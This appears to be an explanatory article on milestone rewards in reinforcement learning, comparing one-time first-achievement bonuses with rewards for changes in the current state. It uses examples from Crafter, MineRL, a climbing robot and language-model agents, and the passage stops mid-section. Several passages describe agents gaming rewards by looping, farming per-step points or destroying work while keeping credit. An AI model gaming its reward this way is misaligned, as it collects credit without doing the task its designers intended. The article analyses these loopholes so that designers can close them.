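# Paying for milestones once or by current state: rewards for tasks where progress can be undone

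## Milestones, rewards and progress that can be undone

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated room or a software project, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. On long tasks, designers often add partial credit for milestones, which are checkable conditions that mark progress, such as a passing test or an object in place. Some milestones last once reached, but many can be undone. A later edit can break a passing test, and a robot can knock over the cup it has just set on the table.

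A designer who rewards milestones must therefore decide what happens to the reward when the agent loses a milestone. One rule gives the reward once, when the agent first reaches the milestone, and the agent keeps that reward even if it later loses the milestone. The other rewards changes in the current state, so losing a milestone subtracts exactly as much reward as reaching it added.

### Episodes, returns and sparse rewards

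An episode is one attempt at a task. It consists of a starting state, the actions the agent takes, and the states that follow from them. In *Travel Back To Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent's episode ends when the agent completes the task, the environment terminates, or the interaction budget runs out. An agent's policy maps what it has seen so far to its next action. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself.

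The return is the sum of the rewards from a given point onwards, and training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. Often a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward more the more steps away it is. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a final reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, where an agent that needs 15 steps to reach the reward gets 0.86 and one that needs 17 gets 0.84. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum, which is safe when episodes have a known length.

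In many tasks the only natural reward comes at the end, and only if the agent succeeds. Such a sparse reward gives the agent little to learn from. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use small grid worlds in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. An agent that explores at random may never reach the goal within its training budget. The usual remedy, called reward shaping, is to add a second reward F to the task's own reward R. The agent trains on R + F, but the designer still judges it on R alone, as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A milestone reward is a kind of F. It is meant to help the agent learn the task, and it does harm if the agent learns to collect it without making progress on the task.

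Much current work on language-model agents uses group-relative training, in which the agent attempts the same task several times and each attempt is judged only against the others. The best-known method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If only success is rewarded and every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the agent learns nothing from the group.

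That is one reason milestones have become popular in this setting. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) combines them with GRPO for agents that operate phone apps. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) splits each attempt into segments at its milestones. It rewards every action in a segment that ends in a completed milestone, and gives more to the actions closest to that milestone. A failed attempt can still earn credit for the part that went well.

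### The two rules

Each milestone i in a task has a positive weight w_i that sets how much it is worth. Let b_i(s) be 1 if milestone i holds in state s and 0 otherwise. Let h_i(t) be 1 if milestone i has held in any state from the start of the episode up to step t, and 0 otherwise. The milestones with h_i = 1 form the milestone record, which can grow during an episode but never shrink. A milestone is lost if it is in the record but no longer holds (h_i = 1 and b_i = 0).

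Two totals follow, one for the record and one for the state as it is now (s_t is the state at step t):

Record(t) = Σ w_i h_i(t)

Now(t) = Σ w_i b_i(s_t)

The first-achievement bonus is the increase in the record total, Record(t+1) − Record(t). It includes each milestone's weight once, at the step where the milestone enters the record, and is never negative because the record cannot shrink. The current-state reward is the change in the present total, Now(t+1) − Now(t). It adds w_i when milestone i begins to hold and subtracts w_i when it stops.

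The current-state rule needs only the states before and after a step, while the first-achievement bonus also needs a memory of earlier steps. Wang and colleagues give the reward code a small data store that persists from step to step, which makes one-time bonuses possible. The store empties between episodes, so the agent can earn the same bonus again in the next episode.

Now(t) is an example of a potential, a number that measures how much progress a state or a history contains. It is a current-state potential because it depends only on the state of the environment at that moment. A potential can also measure partial progress instead of counting yes-or-no milestones. In *Fiatlux*, Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid robot sets up a ladder and changes a light bulb. For most subgoals, their potential is the fraction of the starting distance that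 the robot has closed, kept between 0 and 1. Suppose the old bulb starts 4 metres from the disposal crate. Bringing it to within 1 metre gives a total reward of 0.75. Carrying it back out to 2 metres then subtracts 0.25, and holding it still gives no reward.

Rewards of this kind have a convenient property. Write Φ(t) for the potential at step t and add up the payments over an episode of T steps:

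[Φ(1) − Φ(0)] + [Φ(2) − Φ(1)] + … + [Φ(T) − Φ(T−1)] = Φ(T) − Φ(0)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last potentials remain. In the words of Bushuyeu and colleagues, the sum therefore reflects "where the episode ended, not the best it ever reached".

When the discount factor γ is below 1, the plain differences no longer cancel, because later rewards count for less. The general potential difference is therefore γΦ(t+1) − Φ(t). Multiplying the reward at step t by its discount γ^t gives γ^(t+1)Φ(t+1) − γ^tΦ(t). The terms then cancel as before, and the discounted sum is γ^TΦ(T) − Φ(0).

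Record(t) is a potential too, though one that depends on the history and not on the present state alone. Bahrpeyma makes the relevant point about potentials that follow the current step of a plan: they look as if they change over time, but they are fixed functions of an enlarged state that includes the plan step. The milestone record can join the state in the same way. Without discounting, then, both rules pay potential differences, and they part company over whether the potential includes a memory of what the agent has lost. (Whether such a reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance, depends also on the terminal potential, the value given to the end of the episode, which *HarnessMDP* (2026) sets to zero.)

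### How far apart the two returns can be

Telescoping makes the comparison short. Take γ = 1 and give the end of the episode no special treatment. Over a whole episode the first-achievement bonus pays Record(T) − Record(0), and the current-state rule pays Now(T) − Now(0). At the start the record contains exactly the milestones that already hold, so Record(0) = Now(0). Subtracting one return from the other leaves

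Record(T) − Now(T) = Σ w_i [h_i(T) − b_i(s_T)]

The bracket is 1 for a milestone that held at some time but not at the end, and 0 for every other milestone. The two returns therefore differ by the total weight of the milestones that were lost and not regained.

A loss that the agent repairs before the episode ends therefore doesn't change the total reward under either rule, however often it happens. Under each rule, an agent that breaks a test ten times and fixes it ten times gets the same return as one that never broke it. The two rules also give the same total as each other if every milestone reached during the episode still holds at the end. In such episodes they differ only in timing. The current-state rule subtracts w_i when a milestone is lost and adds it back when the milestone is restored, while the first-achievement bonus gives nothing at either step.

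### Three rules that are easy to mistake for these

A designer who writes "give one point for the key" may end up with a rule that differs from both of those above. The simplest mistake is to give the point at every step while the milestone holds, so that each step earns Now(t) instead of the change in Now(t). Bushuyeu and colleagues considered this approach for their light-bulb task and rejected it because a seated bulb stays seated, so the robot could keep collecting points until time ran out. In their benchmark, an episode can last 72,000 steps, and seating the fresh bulb earns 5 points once. If it earned 5 points at every step, a robot that seated the bulb halfway through a full-length episode and then stood still would collect 180,000 points, while a perfect run under the real rule scores at most 55. Wang and colleagues note more generally that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer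 episodes and delayed endings.

Another variant gives a reward of w_i each time milestone i goes from not holding to holding, and subtracts nothing when it stops holding. The agent can then collect unlimited reward by repeatedly undoing and redoing the same milestone. Murphy gives the hypothetical example of a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it, let go and touch it again. Related cases have happened in practice. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a boat-racing agent that circled a small area to pick up the same items repeatedly and never finished the race. Bahrpeyma cites a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle went round in circles because it received a shaping reward for progress towards the goal.

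Both main rules close this loophole. The first-achievement bonus rewards each milestone only once, and the current-state rule subtracts reward when the agent undoes progress, so a cycle that returns to its starting state earns zero in total. One reward function can also combine the variants. The game-playing agent in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) earns 10 points the first time it reaches certain rows of the board, and also 1 point whenever it moves up a level, even if it has made that move before.

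The best-total-so-far reward is harder to tell apart from the first-achievement bonus, and people often describe the two in the same words. It keeps a single record of the highest total score and pays only when the agent beats it:

Best(t) = the largest value of Now up to step t

with a payment of Best(t+1) − Best(t) at each step. An early and clear case comes from Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, a benchmark built on the Sonic the Hedgehog games. Apart from a bonus for finishing, the benchmark's own reward follows the character's horizontal position, so running right earns and running left costs. For training their learning agents, however, the researchers paid only for increases in the furthest position reached in the episode, so that going back cost nothing. Bushuyeu and colleagues use the same idea for height gained in a separate ladder-climbing task. They use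 it again when they score attempts: an attempt that fails gets partial credit for the largest number of success conditions it satisfied at any one moment, less those that held at the start.

The first-achievement bonus uses a separate record for each milestone, while the best-total-so-far reward uses a single record of the highest total score. They differ when an agent gives up one milestone to reach another of equal weight for the first time. The agent receives the first-achievement bonus for the new milestone, but no best-total-so-far reward, because its total score has not risen.

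In general, Now(T) ≤ Best(T) ≤ Record(T), since any milestone that held at the agent's best moment is also in the record. Best and Record are equal when, at some moment, every milestone the agent ever reached held at once. This is always true of height on a ladder or distance along a level, where holding a higher mark implies holding all the lower ones, which is probably why the two rules are so often treated as the same. Best can be lower than Record when the milestones involve tests, tools or objects that the agent can lose independently of each other.

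### Three runs compared

Suppose a task has three milestones, A, B and C, each worth 1. None of them holds at the start, each gain or loss takes one step, and there is no discounting.

| | Run 1: gains A, gains B, loses A, gains C | Run 2: gains A, B and C, then loses A and B | Run 3: gains A three times, losing it twice in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-achievement bonus | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Best-total-so-far reward | 2 | 3 | 1 |
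| Current-state rule | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Paying each time a milestone is reached | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Paying every step while it holds | 6 | 9 | 3 |

In Run 1 the agent loses A along the way and ends with B and C. Reaching C earns a point under the first-achievement bonus but nothing under the best-total-so-far reward, because it only brings the total back to 2. The current-state rule also gives a point for C, but it has already deducted one for losing A. In Run 2 the agent holds all three milestones at once, so Best and Record are equal. It then loses two of them, so the first-achievement bonus exceeds the current-state reward by 2, the weight of the lost milestones. Run 3 ends with nothing lost, and the three rules in the upper rows all give it 1. Only a rule that rewards repetition ranks Run 3 level with the other runs or, in the per-step case, gives it 3 points for a single milestone.

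Now suppose the task requires all three milestones at the end. All three runs fail, so a sparse final reward gives each of them zero. If they form one group in group-relative training, only the milestone rewards determine what the agent learns from them. Training normalizes each run's reward by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation. With the first-achievement bonus, Runs 1 and 2 get +0.71 each and Run 3 gets −1.41. With the current-state rule, Run 1 gets +1.41 and the other two get −0.71 each. With the best-total-so-far reward, Run 1 gets zero, Run 2 gets +1.22 and Run 3 gets −1.22.

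So two of these rules make the agent in Run 2, which had everything in place and then lost most of it, more likely to repeat what it did, and the third makes it less likely to. Which of these totals should training reward?

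## The case for paying once, when a milestone is first reached

The first-achievement bonus appeals to designers whose agents struggle to reach milestones at all. Repeating a milestone earns nothing, and the rule never takes reward back, so the agent can try actions that might undo some of its progress. Both features suit tasks in which the agent has to use up one milestone to reach the next, and tasks in which it cannot lose a milestone.

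### Spending one milestone to reach the next

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that simplifies Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, builds tools, eats, sleeps and fights off zombies. In each episode, it earns +1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or placing a table, and nothing for repeats. Hafner also judges agents by the share of episodes in which they unlocked each achievement at least once. The bonus is therefore very close to the real objective, and an agent that has used up its wood by the end of an episode still gets credit for collecting it.

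An agent in Crafter has to use up its wood to make progress. *Mars* (2024), a benchmark that builds on the game, prints Crafter settings in which a table uses 2 wood and a wood pickaxe uses 1. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a toolkit for Crafter agents, also lists 2 wood for a table. Suppose a designer kept the same achievements, each worth 1, but applied the current-state rule to them, so that "collect wood" became "has wood now".

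| Step | Wood left | First-achievement bonus | Current-state rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects a piece of wood | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Collects another | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Places a table | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Collects a piece of wood | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Makes a wood pickaxe | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 2 |

Under the current-state rule, the agent earns points for picking up wood but none for the two steps that use it. The rule rewards later tools even less. An iron pickaxe uses one wood, one coal and one iron. An agent that makes it from its last supplies gains one milestone and loses three, for a net loss of 2 points, even though it needs the pickaxe to mine diamonds. The first-achievement bonus gives the agent +1 for making it.

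Hafner did use a current-state rule for health. The agent loses 0.1 for every health point it loses and gets 0.1 back for every point it regains. Because health has a maximum of 9 points, this rule can lower the return by at most 0.9, so rounding the return up gives the number of achievements. For example, an agent that unlocks five achievements and then dies finishes with 4.1.

The iron pickaxe example depends on the weights being equal. A designer could avoid the problem by leaving raw materials off the list, or by making later milestones worth more than the things they consume. The second approach is easy to picture with the reward values in MineRL, a set of research environments built in Minecraft. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, describe a contest in which the agent starts with nothing and must obtain a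 diamond. It earns reward once per episode for each of 12 milestones:

| Points for each | Milestones at this value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log | 1 |
| 2 | Planks | 3 |
| 4 | Stick, crafting table | 11 |
| 8 | Wooden pickaxe | 19 |
| 16 | Cobblestone | 35 |
| 32 | Furnace, stone pickaxe | 99 |
| 64 | Iron ore | 163 |
| 128 | Iron ingot | 291 |
| 256 | Iron pickaxe | 547 |
| 1,024 | Diamond | 1,571 |

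With these values, an agent that spent its last planks on a crafting table would still make a net gain under the current-state rule, because it would gain 4 points and lose 2. So consumption is a strong objection to that rule when all milestones have the same weight, but a much weaker one when later milestones are worth much more than earlier ones.

MineRL also shows how the once-only condition prevents an agent from earning points by repeating a milestone. MineRL's *General Information* page lists a "Dense" version of the diamond task, in which the agent earns the same values every time it obtains an item. The agent can craft a furnace and place it in the world. If digging the furnace up again counts as obtaining it, as the wording implies, then placing it and digging it up 32 times earns 1,024 points, as much as the diamond. In the once-only version, the agent can earn at most 1,571 points,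 the total for all 12 milestones.

The cap also makes it easy to tell from a score how far an agent got. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (Kanervisto, Scheller et al., 2021) reports highest single-episode scores of 35, 99 and 547 for agents trained on the diamond task. Each score matches a running total in the table above. The first agent got as far as cobblestone, the second also made a furnace and a stone pickaxe, and the third reached every milestone except the diamond.

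### Progress that the agent cannot lose

A lemma stays proved, unlike a player's supply of wood, which can run out. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to reward language models during training on long reasoning problems. The method starts from a reference solution and picks out its intermediate results, called reasoning points, for instance by having a language model extract them. It then splits each new attempt into segments and rewards each segment by the increase in the number of these points the attempt has reached so far.

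Fu and colleagues argue that the count of milestones reached can never fall, because a model that goes down a wrong path can always return to an earlier lemma. Their formula is the potential difference from the current-state rule, but when the set of milestones can only grow, the highest count so far always equals the current count, so both rules give the same reward at every step. The main objection to rewarding a milestone only once is that it ignores later losses, and knowledge milestones are never lost.

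The argument holds for what the model has derived, but less well for its chances of finishing. A wrong path uses up tokens, and the model may run out before it returns to a correct one. It may also later reject a correct lemma that is still in the transcript.

A failed attempt keeps the credit for the milestones it reached, which matters most on long problems. Suppose a problem has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. Fu and colleagues show that if only complete success earns a reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training updates shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). With p = 0.5 and n = 20, it shrinks by a factor of about a thousand. With segment rewards, and under some further conditions, the ratio falls no faster than 1/log n.

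Keeping credit after failure can reward a failed attempt more than a successful one. Suppose a reference solution has ten milestones, the last of which is the answer. An attempt that reaches nine of them and then fails would earn 9, while one that finds the answer by a different route might earn only 1. Fu and colleagues correct for this by counting a milestone as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it. An attempt then earns credit for all ten milestones if and only if it reaches the answer.

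They prove that with this correction the best policies are the same as under a reward for the final answer alone, provided that some policy reaches the answer with certainty. This condition matters on hard problems. Suppose one available policy solves the problem half the time and otherwise reaches no points, for an average of five, while another always reaches nine points but never solves it. The second policy earns the higher milestone reward.

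### Rewarding only a new best

A climbing robot can lose progress, but Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) chose not to penalize the loss directly in *APEX*. They trained a humanoid robot to climb onto platforms up to 0.8 metres high, which is more than the length of its legs. Earlier training methods tended to produce jumping, which is hard on the motors and risky on a real machine.

At every step, their reward compares the robot's progress with its best earlier in the episode. For climbing up, progress depends on the positions of the robot's lower body and centre of mass. The robot receives 0 if it strictly beats its earlier best and −1 otherwise. The researchers made the reward depend on history because, if each step were compared only with the one before, the robot could rock backwards and forwards and be rewarded for every forward swing.

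Like the first-achievement bonus, this reward depends on what the robot has already achieved, but it counts only whether the robot beat its previous best, not by how much. In an episode of 500 steps, a robot that rises 80 centimetres in one leap and then holds still sets one new best and scores −499. A robot that rises 2 millimetres at a time sets 400 new bests and scores −100. A first-achievement bonus for getting onto the platform would give both the same reward. Wang, Leng and colleagues see an advantage in not rewarding speed, since the robot can pause until a hand or foot is secure. On its own, the formula would also give a perfect score to a robot that crept upwards at every step and ran out of time just short of the top.

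The other difference concerns lost progress. A robot that slips and needs 30 steps to get back to its previous best receives −1 for each step. The slip itself carries no penalty, but losing 30 points during the recovery gives the robot a reason both to avoid slipping and to recover quickly. An undiscounted first-achievement bonus gives it no reason to do either.

### Ignoring losses without keeping a record

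Some methods for language-model agents reward gains and ignore losses, as the first-achievement bonus does, but don't record which milestones have been reached. One is BEACON, the method in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*. It finds milestones with a function that takes the state before a step, the action, and the state after it, and returns 1 if the step completed a subgoal. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the function detects events such as picking up or heating an object. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it detects page changes that bring the agent closer to the right product.

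A function that takes only one step as its input cannot distinguish the first time an agent picks up a mug from the third. BEACON's published algorithm lists every step at which the function returns 1, and it does not require the milestone to be new. As written, then, it rewards an agent that picks up a mug, puts it down and picks it up again for two milestones, unless the environment signals each subgoal only once.

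BEACON's discounting also favours such loops. The action that completes a milestone gets the full milestone reward, and each earlier action in the segment gets 0.95 times as much as the one after it. In a two-step loop of putting the mug down and picking it up, the average action earns 0.975 of the full reward, compared with about 0.80 in a genuine ten-step search. BEACON then compares each action with the average in the same-numbered segments of other attempts, so the loop can be rated above the search. The repeat also shifts the numbering, so this attempt's second pick-up may be compared with another attempt's heating of the mug.

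The published results show no failure from this. With a small model, BEACON succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. ALFWorld episodes last at most 30 steps, which limits looping, and BEACON also compares whole attempts by their final success.

*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule with the same gap. It infers milestones from the states that successful attempts pass through and rewards each step that brings the agent closer to one. It sets any negative change to zero, so an agent that moves away from a milestone and comes back can earn the reward again. It partly guards against loops by subtracting reward for steps towards "traps", which are states that keep recurring in failed attempts and appear only there.

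### When losing a milestone costs nothing

The most obvious objection to rewarding a milestone only once is that a coding agent that has earned its bonus for a passing test can then break the test without losing the bonus, and earns nothing for repairing it. Defenders can answer that the bonus is seldom the only reward. If success requires the test to pass at the end, an agent that leaves it broken misses the final reward.

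Later milestones can also discourage an agent from undoing its progress. An agent in MineRL that wastes its logs receives no penalty, but without wood it can't make the sticks and tools it needs to earn the remaining points. If it gathers more, its next reward comes when it obtains a new item. This works because each milestone depends on earlier ones. It fails when the milestones are independent tests, because an agent that breaks one can still pass the others. If success is also so rare that every attempt in a group fails, the agent gets no signal that breaking the test was a mistake.

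In an experiment with BEACON, researchers removed the comparison of final success and trained the agent on milestone segments alone. Its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4%. The researchers explain that the agent can learn actions that achieve milestones but later lead to failure. On WebShop, where reaching milestones is more closely tied to completing the task, success fell only from 75.6% to 67.9%. The experiment shows that milestone credit can need a strong final reward beside it, but it does not separate failures caused by losing a milestone from other failures after partial progress.

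Even where milestones depend on each other, the agent must learn to do unrewarded work for a reward that comes much later. *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes an agent for the MineRL contest, notes that collecting more of the same base item earns nothing, yet the agent needs enough base items to craft all its tools. In Hafner's experiments, the best of the trained agents, DreamerV2, collected stone in 42.7% of episodes but made a stone pickaxe in only 0.2%. Human experts made one in 78% of their games. Part of the reason may be that the pickaxe needs fresh wood as well as stone, and the agent has already received its only reward for wood, although it also has to get back to a table with both materials.

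Kanervisto and colleagues tried a compromise in which the agent earned a reward each time it obtained an item it needed, until it had the required amount. This rewards necessary repetition but still caps the reward. They tested it only together with another change, a separate policy for each item. With both changes, the average score rose from 3.8 to 4.5, a difference no larger than the spread between training runs. The score reached 33.5 only when they also scripted the crafting actions. These results don't show whether the compromise helps on its own.

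### Two identical rooms

An agent is in a room with a key on the floor. Picking up the key earns a point if the agent has not touched it in this episode, but nothing if the agent picked it up earlier and put it back. The room looks the same in both cases, so an agent that sees only the room can't predict the reward.

This is a problem for training methods that use a critic, a second network that predicts future reward from the current situation. If both cases come up equally often, the critic's best prediction is half a point, which is wrong in both cases. The current-state rule avoids this problem because it needs no memory of earlier steps.

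In Crafter, an agent can't always tell from its current observation which milestones it has already reached. It sees only an image of its surroundings and its inventory, and Hafner forbids it to observe its achievement counts. For example, an agent that has placed a table, used up its wood and walked away may see the same thing as one that never found a tree.

The simplest remedy is to add a flag to the state for each milestone, showing whether the agent has reached it. The Minecraft agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) receives something similar, the largest number of each item it has held since the episode began, along with its current inventory. Wang, Leng and colleagues gave the climbing robot's best progress so far to the critic, but not to the network that chooses the robot's actions. That is probably enough for climbing, because the robot should keep moving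 towards the goal whatever its earlier best was.

Flags for Crafter's 22 achievements allow about 4.2 million combinations, although many are impossible because one achievement requires another. A reward machine can be more compact. It is a small finite-state machine that changes state when certain events happen and determines the reward for each event. In the key example, the machine starts in the state "no key yet". Picking up the key in that state earns 1 point and moves the machine to "has had the key", where picking it up again earns 0. The agent sees the machine's state along with the room. If n milestones always come in the same order, the machine needs only n + 1 states, but if they can come in any order, it may need as many states as there are combinations of flags.

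Language-model agents often need neither, because the transcript of the episode already contains the earlier pick-up. Fu and colleagues rely on this when they compute their count from the whole attempt so far. The transcript is no longer enough when it grows too long and the software drops its oldest part. That could easily happen under BEACON's settings, which allow a prompt of 7,000 tokens and, on ALFWorld, 30 steps with responses of up to 512 tokens each, for a total of up to 15,360 tokens. A simple fix is to keep a list of the milestones reached at the top of the prompt.

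### One false reading

A rule that never takes reward back also never corrects a mistake. Suppose an agent has not reached a milestone, and that the check for it gives a false positive 2% of the time. If the check runs after each of 50 steps and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

So in about 64% of such episodes, the agent collects and keeps a bonus it hasn't earned. With a single check at the end, the chance is 2%. The chance is also 2% under the current-state rule, even with all 50 checks, because the next correct reading cancels any false gain and only the last reading affects the total.

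In practice, a check's errors are rarely independent. If it misreads a particular screen or file, running it again in the same situation gives the same wrong answer, so 50 checks may carry little more risk of error than one. But training can raise the error rate, because an agent that earns a bonus in such a situation learns to return to it in later episodes.

Paying once has an advantage when the check sometimes misses real milestones. Suppose each check has an independent 2% chance of missing one. If the milestone holds for three checks, the chance that all three miss it is 8 in a million, compared with 2% for a single check at the end.

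A designer can reduce false positives by requiring two positive readings in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that both readings are wrong in any of the 49 neighbouring pairs in a 50-step episode is just under 2%, about the same as for a single final check. When the check produces a score, averaging also helps. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), a learned model scores how well video of a Minecraft agent matches a written goal, and the agent earns reward only when the average of its recent scores reaches a new maximum for the episode. Without averaging, a single false spike would earn a reward and raise the maximum, so real progress afterwards might earn nothing.

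Crafter and MineRL avoid the problem because the game itself keeps an exact count of what the agent has collected and made. The risk is greatest when a learned model judges screenshots or text after every step.

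## The case for paying by the change in the current state

In many tasks, only the state the agent leaves behind matters. If someone asks an agent to repair a database, a table that was correct an hour ago is no use once the agent has overwritten it. The current-state rule suits such tasks because, without discounting, the agent can raise its total reward only by having more milestones in place at the end.

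The rule also gives the agent a reason to repair damage. Breaking a test and then fixing it adds nothing to the total reward under either rule, but once the agent has broken the test, only the current-state rule rewards the agent for fixing it.

### Which cycles earn nothing

The two rules give different totals when an agent reaches a milestone for the first time and then loses it. The agent's total reward is zero under the current-state rule, but equals the milestone's full weight under the first-achievement bonus.

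Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, prove that potential differences are the only rewards of their kind that give zero for every loop. They consider rewards that depend only on the progress score before a step and the score after it. Write F(x, y) for the reward for moving from score x to score y, and h(y) for F(0, y). Three loops are enough for the proof:

- Staying at 0 is a loop, so F(0, 0) = 0.
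- Going from 0 to x and back is a loop, so F(x, 0) = −h(x).
- Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 is a loop, so h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0.

The last line gives F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x), which is a potential difference. The current-state rule is the simplest case, with h(x) = x. The first-achievement bonus isn't a counterexample, because it also depends on the milestone record.

### Scoring work against a hidden answer

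Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, apply the current-state rule to long computing tasks. They built 1,170 synthetic tasks for training language-model agents. In one, the agent must turn six months of messy retail data into a clean database.

A program generates the correct data, including the shop's customers, products and transactions. It writes the data to ordinary files, then damages the files according to a recorded plan, for example by duplicating some records and removing others. The agent sees only the damaged files. The undamaged data serves as an answer key for every stage of the work and for the final result.

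The retail task has nine checks, which cover such things as the table layout, the transaction records and the final summary. Each check v has a weight w_v, and the weights add up to 1. After every turn, a scoring program compares the agent's current files with the hidden data and gives each check a partial score between 0 and 1. The potential combines these scores:

credit(v) = the lowest partial score among v and everything v depends on

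Φ = Σ w_v × credit(v)

The "relations" check, for instance, depends on the "facts" check, which covers the transaction records. Suppose both have a weight of 0.1 and a perfect score. If the agent then overwrites some of the transactions and the facts score falls to 0.4, credit for relations falls to 0.4 as well. The agent loses 0.12 in reward across the two checks, and it gets all of that back if it restores the transactions.

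The agent earns 0.25 times each change in Φ. It also earns 1 point if it submits its work and a separate strict check accepts it. Since Φ starts at 0, the total for an attempt is

R = pass + 0.25 × Φ(T)

where "pass" is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A successful attempt therefore earns 1.25, and a failed one earns at most 0.25. (The last term remains because Hu and colleagues do not set the terminal potential to zero, a choice that can change which policy is best.)

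Training credits each turn with the total reward from that turn to the end of the attempt, minus the group's average at the same turn. Suppose Φ is 0.69, one turn overwrites a table and lowers Φ to 0.26, and the next turn restores the table and Φ. If nothing changes after that, then before the group average is subtracted, the damaging turn gets 0 and the repair gets 0.25 × 0.43, or about 0.11. If the agent never repairs the table, the damaging turn gets −0.11. Under the first-achievement bonus, all of these figures would be 0.

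### Ranking attempts that all fail

Hu and colleagues designed this reward for groups of attempts that all fail. An agent learns nothing from such a group if the only reward is for the final result. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, the probability that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.95^8, or about 66%.

In an experiment to see how the potential helps, two models attempted each of 12 versions of the retail task eight times. All 192 attempts failed, but the potential varied within each of the 24 groups of eight attempts by the same model at the same version. In one group, two attempts submitted an incomplete database, five ran out of room in the model's context, and one built a complete database but never submitted it.

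The final potentials clustered at a few levels, including 0.05, 0.26, 0.69 and 1. The table below uses these levels for a made-up group of four failed attempts, one of which destroys some of its own work. It shows the scores after GRPO's normalization, which cancels the factor of 0.25. Under the first-achievement bonus, each check keeps the highest credit it has had.

| Attempt | Final Φ | Current-state rule | First-achievement bonus |
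|---|---|---|---|
| Stops early | 0.05 | −1.22 | −1.61 |
| Reaches 0.69, then overwrites correct tables | 0.26 | −0.65 | +0.24 |
| Reaches 0.69 and keeps it | 0.69 | +0.51 | +0.24 |
| Completes the database but doesn't submit it | 1.00 | +1.35 | +1.13 |

Training with the current-state rule discourages the attempt that destroyed its work, whereas the first-achievement bonus encourages it as much as the attempt that kept its tables.

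### Results with a 9-billion-parameter model

Hu and colleagues tested the reward by training a 9-billion-parameter model in several ways. They evaluated the model on ALE-CM, a set of 18 computing and mathematics tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, with five attempts per task.

| Training reward | Mean score | Share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts | GPU-hours per training step |
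|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.25 | 0.06 | |
| Final reward only | 0.25 | 0.06 | 16.7 |
| Final reward plus the potential itself at every turn | 0.29 | 0.06 | 9.7 |
| Final reward plus the change in potential | 0.29 | 0.11 | 9.0 |

The difference between 0.11 and 0.06 is one task out of 18 (two versus one), and each result comes from a single training run. The saving in computing time is larger. When only success earns a reward, more groups of attempts have rewards that are all equal, and training discards those groups and samples new attempts to replace them.

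The experiment supports giving partial credit, but it can't show whether taking credit back for lost work helped, because no version was trained with a first-achievement bonus. The closest comparison is the third row, where the agent earns the potential again at every turn. That agent reached the same mean score, although Hu and colleagues report that more of its attempts ran out of context before submitting.

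### Evidence that stops being valid

In ViStep-RL, a milestone is a piece of evidence that the agent can lose. The agent looks at a series of images one at a time, and when it moves to the next image, the previous one disappears from its prompt, along with any text the agent read from it. To use that information later, the agent must store it with a record of the source image and the tool that produced it. In one task, the agent reads a word in each of three images and must later say which image contained the word "think".

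A hidden graph lists the subgoals of each task and their prerequisites. A subgoal counts as verified only if its own evidence and every subgoal it depends on are valid. The potential is the weighted share of verified subgoals, and the verifier recalculates it after every action. If a stored record is deleted or corrupted, the agent loses credit for that record and for everything that relies on it. In a graph with eight equal subgoals, corrupting a record that supports two verified subgoals lowers the potential by 3/8. Without the prerequisite rule, it would lower the potential by only 1/8, and the agent would keep credit for conclusions that no longer had a valid source.

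One part of the training reward works more like a milestone record. The agent gets partial credit for a search based on the share of the required records that its searches have returned so far. That share cannot fall, so the agent keeps the credit even if a record it found becomes invalid later. Chen and colleagues use this extra credit only in training, not in the reported scores.

The agent's reward for an action is the change in potential, minus a penalty if the action was an error. In a graph of eight subgoals, the penalty is 1/8. If the agent loses a piece of evidence and regains it, the two changes in potential cancel, but any errors along the way still lower its total reward.

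ViStep-RL weights each action by its immediate reward, so an action that destroys evidence gets a negative weight even if the agent repairs the damage on the next step. In TEV, a quick repair cancels the penalty. ViStep-RL's penalty identifies the damaging action more directly, but it would apply equally to a loss of evidence that the task requires.

### The gain over paying at every step

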